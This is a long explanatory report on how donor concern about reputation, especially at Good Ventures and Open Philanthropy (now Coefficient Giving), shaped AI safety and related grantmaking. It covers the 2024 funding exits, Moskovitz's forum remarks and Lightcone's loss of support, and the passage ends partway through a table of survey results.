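# Reputational caution among AI safety funders and its effect on advocacy

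## Who funds AI safety and why its donors came to worry about their associations

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. The work includes technical research, studying what governments might do, and persuading them to do it. Little of this has paying customers, so it depends heavily on donations. For most of the past decade, the largest share has come from a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, an organization they co-founded, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

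### Effective altruism, the rationalists and AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Its first followers gave mostly to global health, guided by estimates of how many lives a dollar could save. The same kind of estimate led some of them to AI, because a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a certain but modest one, and an extra dollar does more good on a problem that almost nobody funds. Coefficient Giving's CEO, Alexander Berger, gives roughly this account in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), saying that the danger looked improbable a decade ago but deserved attention because so much was at stake.

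The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 to teach better reasoning. Yudkowsky had already spent years arguing that a machine smarter than people might destroy them, so the community discussed that danger from the start. Many people belong to both circles, but the rationalists have their own norms. The most important is that members should be free to argue openly for any idea, however bad it looks to outsiders. That norm is awkward for a donor who has to answer for what grantees say.

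Together, the two circles supplied much of the early staff and money for AI safety, though the sums were small. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from EA sources in 2019. Open Philanthropy began making AI safety grants in 2015. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled that the risks felt speculative to most people then, and that she did not fully share her colleagues' urgency until years of AI progress changed her mind.

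### How a grant is made

Tuna and Moskovitz never hired staff for their foundation, Good Ventures. They worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a separate research project that other donors could eventually use too. That project became independent in June 2017 as Open Philanthropy (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures relies almost completely on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. In 2023, the foundation paid out $575 million on those recommendations and about $4 million in other areas of interest to it, according to its *How do we decide what to fund?*

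Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. A staff investigator finds a potential grantee, talks with the people there and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation follows, which typically lasts one to three months and takes the applicant around 20 hours. The investigator then writes a fuller case, which managers and leadership approve or reject. If they approve it, a formal recommendation goes to the funder, often the Good Ventures Foundation, which runs legal checks and decides whether to pay.

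More than 99.5% of the grants that staff conditionally approve are funded, and most of the exceptions occur because grantees change their plans. But the donors have more influence than this rate suggests, because it covers only the grants that staff chose to put forward, and staff have little reason to spend months investigating something they know Good Ventures will not fund. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the staff acknowledged that they sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures opts not to pursue, and these refusals need not appear in the approval rate. The donors also sit on the board of the company that employs the grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four members: Tuna, who chairs the board, Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell.

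Open Philanthropy paid some attention to its own exposure before any of the scandals. Helen Toner, who managed the grant process in its early years and later sat on OpenAI's board, described the approval standards in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a post with an update from March 2017. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of each program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. The last tenth did not have to meet either standard, but it still had to pass basic checks against grants that would create risks for Open Philanthropy itself.

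### Why one donor's preferences can shape a field

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide for grant seekers, ranks Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder of AI safety. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, counts about $324 million in Coefficient Giving's listed AI grants for 2025. Most of the money it advises on still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy estimated that other donors supplied about 15% of what it raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes. A group that loses funding from Good Ventures therefore has few funders of similar size to turn to, so the foundation's exit from several areas in June 2024 mattered a great deal.

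A central funder's misjudgment can hold back a whole line of work even when reputation plays no part. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. Berger later wrote that this had been too slow because the organization had struggled to hire senior people, had been disappointed by its earlier grants, and had not noticed quickly enough that better AI models were making the research more productive. Independent funders, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, provided some money in the meantime, and Open Philanthropy's staff later said they were glad of it.

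The source of money also affects what it can do in policy work, because a policy group has to persuade people who may look up its donors. Coefficient Giving gave the example of right-of-center groups (US policy organizations that identify with conservative, Republican or right-libertarian politics), which benefit from having donors who are recognizably on the right. Many grantees also want less than half of their budget to come from any single source. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half of its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept roughly one more from Good Ventures, so going without that outside dollar can cost the group about two dollars.

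### Who can pay for lobbying

US tax law further narrows the choice of donors. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the law limits the charity's lobbying, meaning its attempts to influence particular legislation. Under the spending test that many charities choose, a small charity may spend up to a fifth of its budget on lobbying. The permitted share falls as the budget grows, and no charity using the test may spend more than $1 million a year. Research and general education do not count toward the limit. Private foundations face a stricter rule, since they owe penalty taxes on money they spend on lobbying or earmark for it.

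A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may lobby without limit for its mission, but donors generally get no deduction for supporting it. Money that a rich person has already placed in a foundation is hard to use for lobbying, so a 501(c)(4) needs donors willing to give money they still own, a smaller pool than the one that funds research. The network around Good Ventures has a 501(c)(4) for this purpose, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. Grants that involve lobbying still require more paperwork, and Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2024 that its funding partner might take a few months to approve one, while a standard grant to a US charity could take a few weeks.

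### FTX, Congress and OpenAI

FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was probably the best-known effective altruist and had said he went into finance to give the proceeds away. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. His main charitable venture, the FTX Future Fund, had launched only in February 2022, and its sudden end left a sizable gap in funding for AI safety and pandemic prevention. FTX's collapse also left Moskovitz and Tuna as by far the most prominent donors whom the public could connect with effective altruism, just when that connection had become embarrassing.

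The grants themselves came under criticism in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarized the findings for Fortune. Three senators (the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young) were helping Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, run the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just presented plans for licensing AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits cover such salaries, but critics told Politico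 that it was a conflict of interest and that the network was steering Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind technology companies sooner.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a roughly year-old nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year posts in government and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* identified Open Philanthropy as Horizon's first funder and as an early backer of OpenAI. Horizon had publicly announced that summer that its fellows were starting work in Congress and the agencies, so Lazzaro overstated the case in calling the influence covert. The complaint about conflicts of interest was harder to dismiss. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies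 in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon answered that the program pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for ideology.

Donors could conclude from the coverage that they risked criticism however they were described. Lazzaro grouped the fellowships with lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as another way for Silicon Valley to influence its own regulation. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation retold the same Politico story as one about the work of a "left-wing" philanthropy. The Examiner, also a conservative outlet, put the link to EA in its headline. The Politico article was part of a series by the reporter Brendan Bordelon on networks around AI safety, EA and Open Philanthropy, according to the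 *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a list kept on LessWrong.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had lost their seats. They included Toner, the former Open Philanthropy employee, and Tasha McCauley, who also had ties to EA. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The directors had not given AI risk as their reason, but much of the commentary treated the affair as a failed EA coup, and that interpretation persisted.

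Reviewing 2024, Berger described a more organized and vocal lobby against AI safety regulation and wondered whether avoidable oversteps by safety advocates had helped provoke it. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen listed bipartisanship among the principles guiding their grants, because US AI safety legislation would need votes from both parties. In September 2026, Berger told Smith that the EA label carried "a lot of baggage" and had taken reputational hits, but added that Coefficient Giving still funded much of the movement's infrastructure.

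### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy did not cite that history when it became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, though the history is an obvious guess at the motive. Naina Bajekal, its communications director, explained the change in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Outsiders saw Open Philanthropy as synonymous with Good Ventures, which was becoming less accurate as other donors joined. People also confused it with better-known organizations, and some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI. The word "open" had referred partly to unusual transparency, such as publishing notes of nearly every conversation with experts, but the staff had since scaled this back. In a companion essay (Coefficient Giving, 2025), Berger called the organization's growing work with other donors a key reason for the change.

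Neither text mentions effective altruism (EA), and the organization said at the time that its relationship with the movement would not change. In a Vox interview partly preserved in QOSHE's *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), the interviewer called EA the movement with which Open Philanthropy was "inescapably associated", and Berger attributed the new name to the original ambition to serve many donors. His explanation fits the funding figures fairly well. Funds from donors other than Good Ventures passed $100 million in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. Distance from EA was not among the reasons the organization gave, though this is weak evidence, since an organization that wanted such distance might well have kept quiet about it.

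The donors' choices have become harder to follow because each program is now a fund that other donors can join, and separate pages of featured grants for each fund have replaced the central database.

### From a donor's worry to a hearing in Washington

For donors' caution to have made Republicans, or anyone else, stop listening to AI safety advocates, several things must happen in order. First, a donor must worry that an association could be damaging. Second, that worry must change a grant decision, so that a group gets less money, or none, because of how the grant might look. This is reputational caution in the strict sense. Third, grantees and prospective grantees must respond by changing their behavior, for instance by dropping work they expect the donor to dislike. Fourth, these changes must reduce advocacy capacity, meaning the money, staff, skills and relationships available for persuading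 officials and the public. Finally, the loss of capacity must reduce reach, which shows in meetings, allies, bill sponsors and votes. Any step may fail to lead to the next. Another donor may step in, and a group with plenty of money may still fail to get a meeting.

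## How a donor's concern about association changes which grants get made

Moskovitz gave the fullest account of how concern about association affects Good Ventures' grants. When the foundation announced in June 2024 that it was leaving several areas, he answered questions at length on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He has since deleted his account, so the forum labels his comments anonymous, as it does some by other people. A saved copy of his profile and replies that address him by name show which comments are his.

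Good Ventures said in the announcement that it had expanded quickly, that the number of areas had stretched it too thin, and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to and had time to engage with. It added that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

Some readers doubted this. One asked why research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally) should take more of the donors' capacity than technical AI safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought the donors did not consider the work valuable and Open Philanthropy had no time to convince them. He also suspected they disliked grants that could hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in a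 way that might harm them in other ways. Habryka had a stake in this, since Lightcone was among the organizations losing support.

### Costs other than money

Moskovitz replied that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". Making a grant can require all of these from a donor, in addition to money. He thought the term "PR risk" was too narrow to cover them. He wrote that capital had felt almost infinite during the years of expansion, and that he had assumed everything else was too.

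Moskovitz gave two examples. The first was work in national politics, which he described as a stressful side hustle in that election year. He was anxious about "potential retribution" but believed in the work and was doing it anyway. The second was insect welfare, where the money could have gone to chickens, cows or pigs instead. He had thought about it for a long time and was open to persuasion, but he was not yet persuaded and would rather someone who felt strongly about it took over. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing.

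So Moskovitz put up with frightening consequences from work he believed in, but grew tired of much milder ones from work he didn't. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said the cuts fell roughly where "low conviction" met the "highest pain potential". This helps answer another commenter's objection that most of the past year's bad press about EA concerned areas Good Ventures would keep funding, especially AI risk. A donor who cared only about avoiding bad press would have cut those areas first. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue, and said he belonged to the "less is less" school of PR. He apparently wanted fewer controversies, but would accept the ones he thought were worth having.

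### Why an intermediary gives little protection

A donor who worries about association might let someone else choose the grants. One commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large lump sum to a legally independent organization. If that organization then funded something strange, the donors could tell critics that they had no control over the decision.

Moskovitz had once proposed this to his team, which told him it was naive to expect critics to accept such an answer. He had come to agree. He wrote that the world held him and his colleagues responsible for whatever followed from their decisions, no matter who made the decisions in between.

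Moskovitz cited as evidence the case of Chesa Boudin, a progressive district attorney whom San Francisco voters recalled in 2022. He said people in the city knew him and his colleagues as Boudin supporters and largely reviled them for it. He had not voted for Boudin or in the recall. The only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this helped only a little.

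Better vetting would not have solved the problem in this case, because an investigator who examined the grant in 2019 could not have found an endorsement that the group had not yet made. The only sure protection would have been to avoid politically active groups altogether, which would have ruled out a great deal of useful policy work.

Moskovitz drew a similar lesson from FTX. Habryka argued that a new large donor should set up a separate institution, partly so that its choices would reflect less on Good Ventures. Moskovitz answered that having a separate foundation around had not protected him before. Outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's [Sam Bankman-Fried's] worldview", although FTX's money had never been his. Declining a grant would have prevented the link to Boudin, but the link to Bankman-Fried came from a movement that he and Moskovitz both supported, so no decision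 about an individual grant could have removed it. A donor who worries about that kind of association has to keep some distance from the movement itself.

Habryka accepted that an endowment would not protect the donors' reputation, but he still favored one because it would make the field less dependent on a single funder. He also doubted that Moskovitz needed to defend so much. He argued that billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without explaining themselves, with little harm to their other resources, so a donor could give to good projects and leave the arguments to others. That may hold for many grants, but it fits policy work less well, because a policy group's donor also needs officials to take the group seriously, and because the Boudin grant brought hostility that Moskovitz had done nothing to invite.

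### Image, responsibility, conviction or time

Moskovitz's first reply to Habryka caused much of the later confusion. He wrote that the guess about reputation and weirdness was "basically right", though he thought such grants harmed the EA brand as well as him and Tuna. Research on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think AI safety is about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

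Readers took Moskovitz to mean that Good Ventures was cutting grants to protect its image. He then withdrew the statement, writing that everyone had misunderstood what he was affirming. Habryka's sentence had offered two possibilities, reputation or other drawbacks of weirdness, and Moskovitz had been glad to see the second. He asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. Habryka said that he had not meant only PR either, and another commenter told Moskovitz that the misreading was reasonable because some of his comments were short and ambiguous.

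The withdrawal is evidence that image was not his only motive, but image may still have played a part. Harm to the "brand" is hard to understand as anything but harm to reputation. He also wrote, and did not take back, that he could not separate himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise".

Moskovitz wrote that he did not want to wake up to somebody he loathed getting a platform "only to discover I paid for the platform". He did not name the person. He blamed the rationalist norm of decoupling, which means judging an idea separately from its author's other beliefs. He thought the norm made room for people with fringe opinions, even at events rationalists did not run. He said he could not choose EA's norms, but he could choose whether to "fuel" them.

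This complaint doesn't depend on the public finding out. He would presumably have hated what the gift paid for even if he had made it in secret. One forum commenter, who admitted to knowing little of the background, later wrote that they thought the objection was basically a moral one about racism, and that people often bring up reputation because it is quicker than having that argument with rationalists.

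The evidence for low conviction is also direct, since Good Ventures had said it wanted its leaders to feel more bought in. Moskovitz wrote that he generally believed the dropped areas were all valuable in expectation, but he was not convinced enough to take on the worry and arguments that came with them.

Habryka urged Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone's work reduced AI risk, or to evaluate it himself if he had the time. Moskovitz answered that time was the problem. He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the outcomes too often to trust the community by default. He had first tried to take "a scalpel to the problem", but his impressions when a grant was made did not predict well enough how it would turn out. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either, so he decided he needed broad strokes.

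These explanations overlap, but an applicant would have to respond to each differently. Good arguments might win over a donor who lacks conviction. A donor who lacks time needs a delegate he trusts. A donor who is worried about his image might give anonymously, though his identity could come out. But if a donor feels personally responsible for what his money does, the applicant probably has to find another donor. Moskovitz kept recommending this, and he said explicitly that he favored others funding this work.

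The explanation that best fits Moskovitz's comments is that he felt responsible for more grants than he had time to examine. He was also concerned about his image, but that concern alone fits badly with his remark about platforms and his decision to keep funding AI safety. This reading is uncertain because donors have reason to present their motives as principled rather than vain, and because he was withholding information. He told a questioner that he would not explain specific decisions, since any extra information gave people more to attack, and that the attitude in EA communities was "give an inch, fight a mile". He later explained that he had meant attacks from effective altruists, some of whom were also sending him private messages, and not from hostile outsiders.

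### A simple rule for the decision

Most of this reasoning fits a short rule, although Moskovitz never put it as a formula. The donor funds a project when

B > M + (w × N)

B is the good the donor expects from the grant, and M is the good the same money would do elsewhere. N is the non-monetary cost at its ordinary value, and w is the weight the donor gives it at the time. B, M and N must be in the same unit, such as dollars of the donor's usual giving. If N is zero, the rule becomes the familiar EA test of whether a project beats the next best use of the money.

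A hypothetical donor expects a $200,000 grant to do as much good as $500,000 of usual giving. In a quiet year, the attention and political standing the grant uses up are worth $100,000 and w is 1, so the full cost is $300,000 and the donor makes the grant. In an election year with several other disputes under way, w might be 4. The full cost is then $600,000, and the donor declines even though the project is as good as before.

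A grant ten times as large would still be worth making in the same bad year. It would do $5 million of good for $2 million, and if it caused no more trouble than the small grant, that trouble would offset only $400,000 of the good. Larger grants probably do cause somewhat more trouble, but even a small one can provoke a serious dispute. This would explain why small areas were hit hardest. Moskovitz said that neither insect welfare nor digital minds needed much money, but he still wanted someone else to fund both.

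How much a donor's concern about association matters also depends on everything else the donor funds. Moskovitz wrote that as Good Ventures expanded, each additional area increasingly had some element of this problem, and that he put up with it for a long time "until it became too much". A grantee could therefore lose support because the foundation had added other areas, even if the grantee had done nothing differently.

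The stress of making a grant falls on the donor, so another donor who has more time or is less bothered by criticism could fund the same project more easily. But damage to the movement's reputation affects everyone in it, whoever funds the project. One commenter raised this in response to Moskovitz's hope that more funders would spread the burden, arguing that other funders might care less about how the movement looks and that FTX had quickly funded things that later embarrassed everyone. Moskovitz conceded that spreading grants among funders reduces only some of the risks, some of the time, but he also wanted to share the work of deciding, persuading and defending.

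Under the rule, N counts against a grant, but Habryka thought it was a benefit for some grants. He argued that the community's willingness to pursue strange questions had attracted many of its most capable people and other large donors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. He thought Good Ventures would lose the field money and respect by avoiding such questions, and he warned that giving way to reputational threats would invite more of them. Moskovitz found the claim about donors counterintuitive. He had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders, and he thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. Both offered only impressions, and the behavior of a few very rich people would be weak evidence anyway.

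Personal responsibility is the hardest part to fit into the rule. Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community "even if it seems to have positive EV", or expected effects that are good on balance. This looks more like a veto, although one could represent it as an enormous weight. If it is a veto, better evidence of a project's benefits will not change the funding decision.

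### How harmless projects get refused

The rule describes a donor who looks at each proposal, but staff usually decide which proposals the donor sees. Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton interviewed Habryka about this in April 2025 for the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. His main claim was that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a good project with little reputational risk could still be turned down if the risk was not "obviously" low, because staff did not have enough communication with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

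An example with invented numbers shows how much harm this could do. Suppose staff like 100 proposals on their merits, but the donor would object to being associated with 10 of them. Staff try to guess which 10. They correctly flag 9, but they also flag 27 of the other 90, because many projects look a little risky to staff who cannot ask the donor. They then drop all 36 flagged proposals.

| | Donor would object | Donor would not object | Total |
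|---|---|---|---|
| Staff flag and drop | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Staff send to donor | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Staff refuse 36 proposals, and 27 of those refusals, or three-quarters, are mistakes, even though staff catch 90% of the real problems and clear 70% of the harmless projects. Harmless projects are so much more common that a modest error rate among them produces more refusals than the real problems do. If the donor objected to 30 proposals instead of 10, the same error rates would lead to 48 refusals, of which 21, or about 44%, would be mistakes. Guessing therefore does the most damage when the donor is fairly tolerant.

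The donor would see little of this. He objects to only one of the 64 proposals that reach him, so he approves over 98% and might reasonably conclude that he is hardly restricting anybody.

If staff could ask the donor about the 36 flagged proposals, the 27 harmless ones would go through. At half an hour each, though, the conversations would take 18 hours of his scarce time. Asking about types of project would take less time, because a few answers could settle many cases. But Moskovitz's experience with the scalpel suggests that this approach has a limit too. If he could not tell at the outset which grants he would come to regret, asking him would correct the staff's guesses about his present opinion but still leave him exposed to surprises like Boudin.

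It is difficult to establish how accurately Habryka's account describes Open Philanthropy. The podcast's hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, which neither they nor Habryka was happy about. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response instead. The hosts linked to the response and included a reading of it at the end. When a listener objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the reputational explanation too simple, Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the general outline and was frustrated by particular misreadings.

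Open Philanthropy's staff had already disputed similar claims. In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser of its AI governance and policy team wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that most of the guesses he had heard about why it declined a project were wrong. He said that, like most funders, it turned down the vast majority of what it saw, for many reasons. Often it thought the work was good but considered itself the wrong funder, or had other priorities that quarter. He described Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI funders it advised. He added that when Good Ventures was not a good fit, staff recommended strong projects to other donors, including projects that engage conservatives. A flagged proposal may therefore still find money, although Muehlhauser acknowledged that the other donors decline most of what staff recommend to them.

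Habryka replied to Muehlhauser that he expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of a project's value to be least accurate where Good Ventures had strong opinions related to reputation. Staff have to stay aligned with their main donor, and long disagreements are tiring, so over time they may come to rate such projects lower without noticing why. In the example, some harmless proposals would then never be among the 100 that staff like.

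Berger's comments in June 2024 partly support the idea of screening. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would have a higher bar for recommending grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited capacity, and that its staff would face more constraints on what they could fund. He also said that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy in weighing the pros and cons of the cuts. So staff considered the non-financial downsides for the donors before recommending a grant. Berger gave no figures on how often they misjudged those downsides.

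Habryka's claim concerns projects that Moskovitz would have approved if anyone had asked him, so not every refusal of a harmless project is a mistake in Habryka's sense. Moskovitz chose to exclude broad categories knowing that they would cover some good work, and he wrote that he preferred to "leave potential value on the table". Staff who turned down a project because it fell into one of those categories were following his wishes, and a longer conversation would probably not have saved it. The projects he would have approved are very hard for an outsider to count, because he never sees the proposals and the applicants may never learn why they were refused.

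## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which it said together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole program, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas. By default, it would also stop expanding into new causes in the near term. It had already told the immediately affected grantees, and it apologized to them.

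Berger shared the announcement on the EA Forum and apologized for Open Philanthropy's failure to see the change coming, though the decision was Good Ventures' own. One anonymous commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's own leaders also wanted to drop these areas. The commenter claimed that staff were told only that the work was over, when they could have been told to look for another donor. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy would gladly work on these areas with other funders, and Moskovitz agreed. The commenter gave no evidence that others could check, so the official account is better supported, though it reveals little about what Open Philanthropy's leaders privately thought of the cuts.

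### Rebuilding the list

Neither organization published a list of what it was dropping. Berger named only research on digital minds, and commenters pointed out that other donors could hardly fill gaps they did not know about. A November 2024 EA Forum thread called *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* drew replies from Rethink Priorities (a research organization), the Shrimp Welfare Project, Leaf (which works with teenagers), and a foundation that supports scientists who study insects.

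Some of the secrecy came from grantees. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and conducts research on the welfare of animals in nature, described its situation in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024). In the comments on that post, its author explained that the Navigation Fund, a newer foundation that stepped in to fund the animal groups, had not named them all because at least one apparently thought the publicity would hurt it. The author suggested guessing the names by taking the groups that received recurring grants from Open Philanthropy's farm animal program in 2023 and removing those that worked on farmed vertebrates.

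The statements of donors, staff and grantees support the following list.

| Area | What changed | Who said so | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Good Ventures declined to enter the field | Berger | Confirmed |
| Wild animal welfare | No new grants | Wild Animal Initiative, Rethink Priorities | Confirmed by grantees |
| Shrimp, insects and other invertebrates | No new grants | Rethink Priorities, Shrimp Welfare Project | Confirmed by grantees |
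| Rationalist community building | No new grants, even to groups that also do other work | Habryka, and Moskovitz in general terms | Confirmed in outline, exact limits unclear |
| Some right-of-center AI policy and macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-term future) | Limits that Good Ventures loosened in October 2025 | Berger, and Muehlhauser on right-of-center work | Confirmed in outline for AI policy, implied for macrostrategy, starting date unclear |
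| Community building among minors | Open Philanthropy stopped these grants | Leaf | Reported by a grantee, link to Good Ventures unconfirmed |
| Gene editing | Possibly dropped | One forum commenter | Unconfirmed |

Berger called digital minds a possible new focus area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, so Good Ventures was mostly refusing to start funding it, rather than withdrawing existing support as in the other areas. The commenter who listed gene editing also listed the animal areas and digital minds. Another reader asked for the source, but no answer appears in the discussion.

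Not every funding change or gap in this period came from a Good Ventures exit. Later in 2024, Open Philanthropy moved its funding for EA student groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and stopped paying undergraduates to organize groups on AI safety and other topics. Its staff explained that students already had to discuss unusual ideas and should not have to defend unusual payments too. That is a reputational argument, but the staff presented the decision as their own and said that Good Ventures was not leaving EA student groups. One of the people behind Manifund wrote in the November thread that neither Manifund nor Manifest, a related forecasting conference, had ever received Open Philanthropy money.

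### How much money the exits involved

Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year, so "less than 5%" means less than about $30 million across all causes, including AI, farm animals and global health. The actual amount could be much smaller.

The amounts that grantees have made public add up to far less than the ceiling. Open Philanthropy was giving Wild Animal Initiative about $2 million a year, roughly half its budget. The Navigation Fund agreed to continue support for New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program at about $200,000 a year, so the program probably received about that much before. Open Philanthropy's last grants to Lightcone Infrastructure averaged about $1.5 million a year. Together these come to $3.7 million, or about an eighth of the ceiling. That total excludes the insect scientists, several rationalist programs and the Shrimp Welfare Project, which depended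 on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its funding, because none of them gave an annual amount in the thread.

The payments also continued well after the announcement. The university program had money until August 2025, the Shrimp Welfare Project until the end of 2025, and Wild Animal Initiative until June 2026. Comparing these groups' budgets in 2023 and 2024 would therefore miss much of the effect.

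Both percentages Good Ventures published cover only its existing grants, not what it would have funded next. Wild Animal Initiative had expected Open Philanthropy to support several new projects, perhaps including a field trial of birth control for city rats. Work on digital minds might have grown into a whole program.

Dollars are also a poor measure of what the grantmakers lost. Habryka predicted that a survey of Open Philanthropy's staff would show they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants, which he called a huge shift. In what appears to be his reply, Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said "huge" was a judgment call. The dropped areas received a few percent of the money but may have included a larger share of the grants staff valued most, because these areas were small and had few other funders.

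### Topics or whole organizations

In June 2024, Habryka told Moskovitz that the policy looked more like a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions than a withdrawal from particular sub-causes. He based this on an email he had received and on what he had heard from others. Later that year, he wrote on LessWrong that groups associated with certain ideas could get nothing from Open Philanthropy, however cost-effective their other work was. When a foundation leaves a sub-cause, a group that works on several topics would normally expect to lose only its funding for that topic.

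Habryka's examples were Lightcone, the summer programs SPARC and ESPR for mathematically talented teenagers, and Czech groups building local AI safety and rationalist communities. He said that several Open Philanthropy staff members, whom he did not name, had confirmed the rule to him, with occasional exceptions for groups that spent only a small fraction of their effort on the excluded work.

Moskovitz at first took the remark about a blacklist as an accusation of lying. He then accepted part of the description, writing that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". Habryka answered that the announcement should have made it clearer that the policy resembled a blacklist, but that he would not call it a lie. The two therefore agreed that some exclusions went beyond topics. They still disagreed about whether this was wise, and neither said exactly where the limits were.

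### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would not accept any future recommendation to fund Lightcone. He described a rule against funding groups that did almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if it was only a fraction of their work and there was a strong case for funding them on other grounds. He found the rule's limits confusing and thought the people involved were still working them out, but said they clearly excluded Lightcone.

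Open Philanthropy had started to withdraw from Lightcone before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. The previous round was apparently larger. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists $4.5 million over two years from September 2022, though the site marks this entry as having failed its source check. Habryka recalled that in the 2023 round, Open Philanthropy's staff kept Lightcone waiting for six months and then unexpectedly told him they would fund only LessWrong. So the later exclusion mainly meant that Lightcone could not renew its funding for LessWrong.

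Good Ventures' refusal made Lightcone's recovery harder, but it can't have caused most of the decline, which came first. Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million, and Habryka placed this change mostly in 2023. FTX was a major reason. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from the FTX Future Fund and spent the equivalent of another 15% on legal fees. A settlement with the FTX estate then reduced what Lightcone could expect from its remaining large funder.

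Doubts about effectiveness do not explain the exclusion well. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people whom it considered to be doing good work in its priority areas, and asked what had helped them get there. It weighted the answers by how much impact it expected each person to have. Habryka published some of the results as the cost of one "impact point":

| Program | Cost per impact point |
|---|---|
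| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 |

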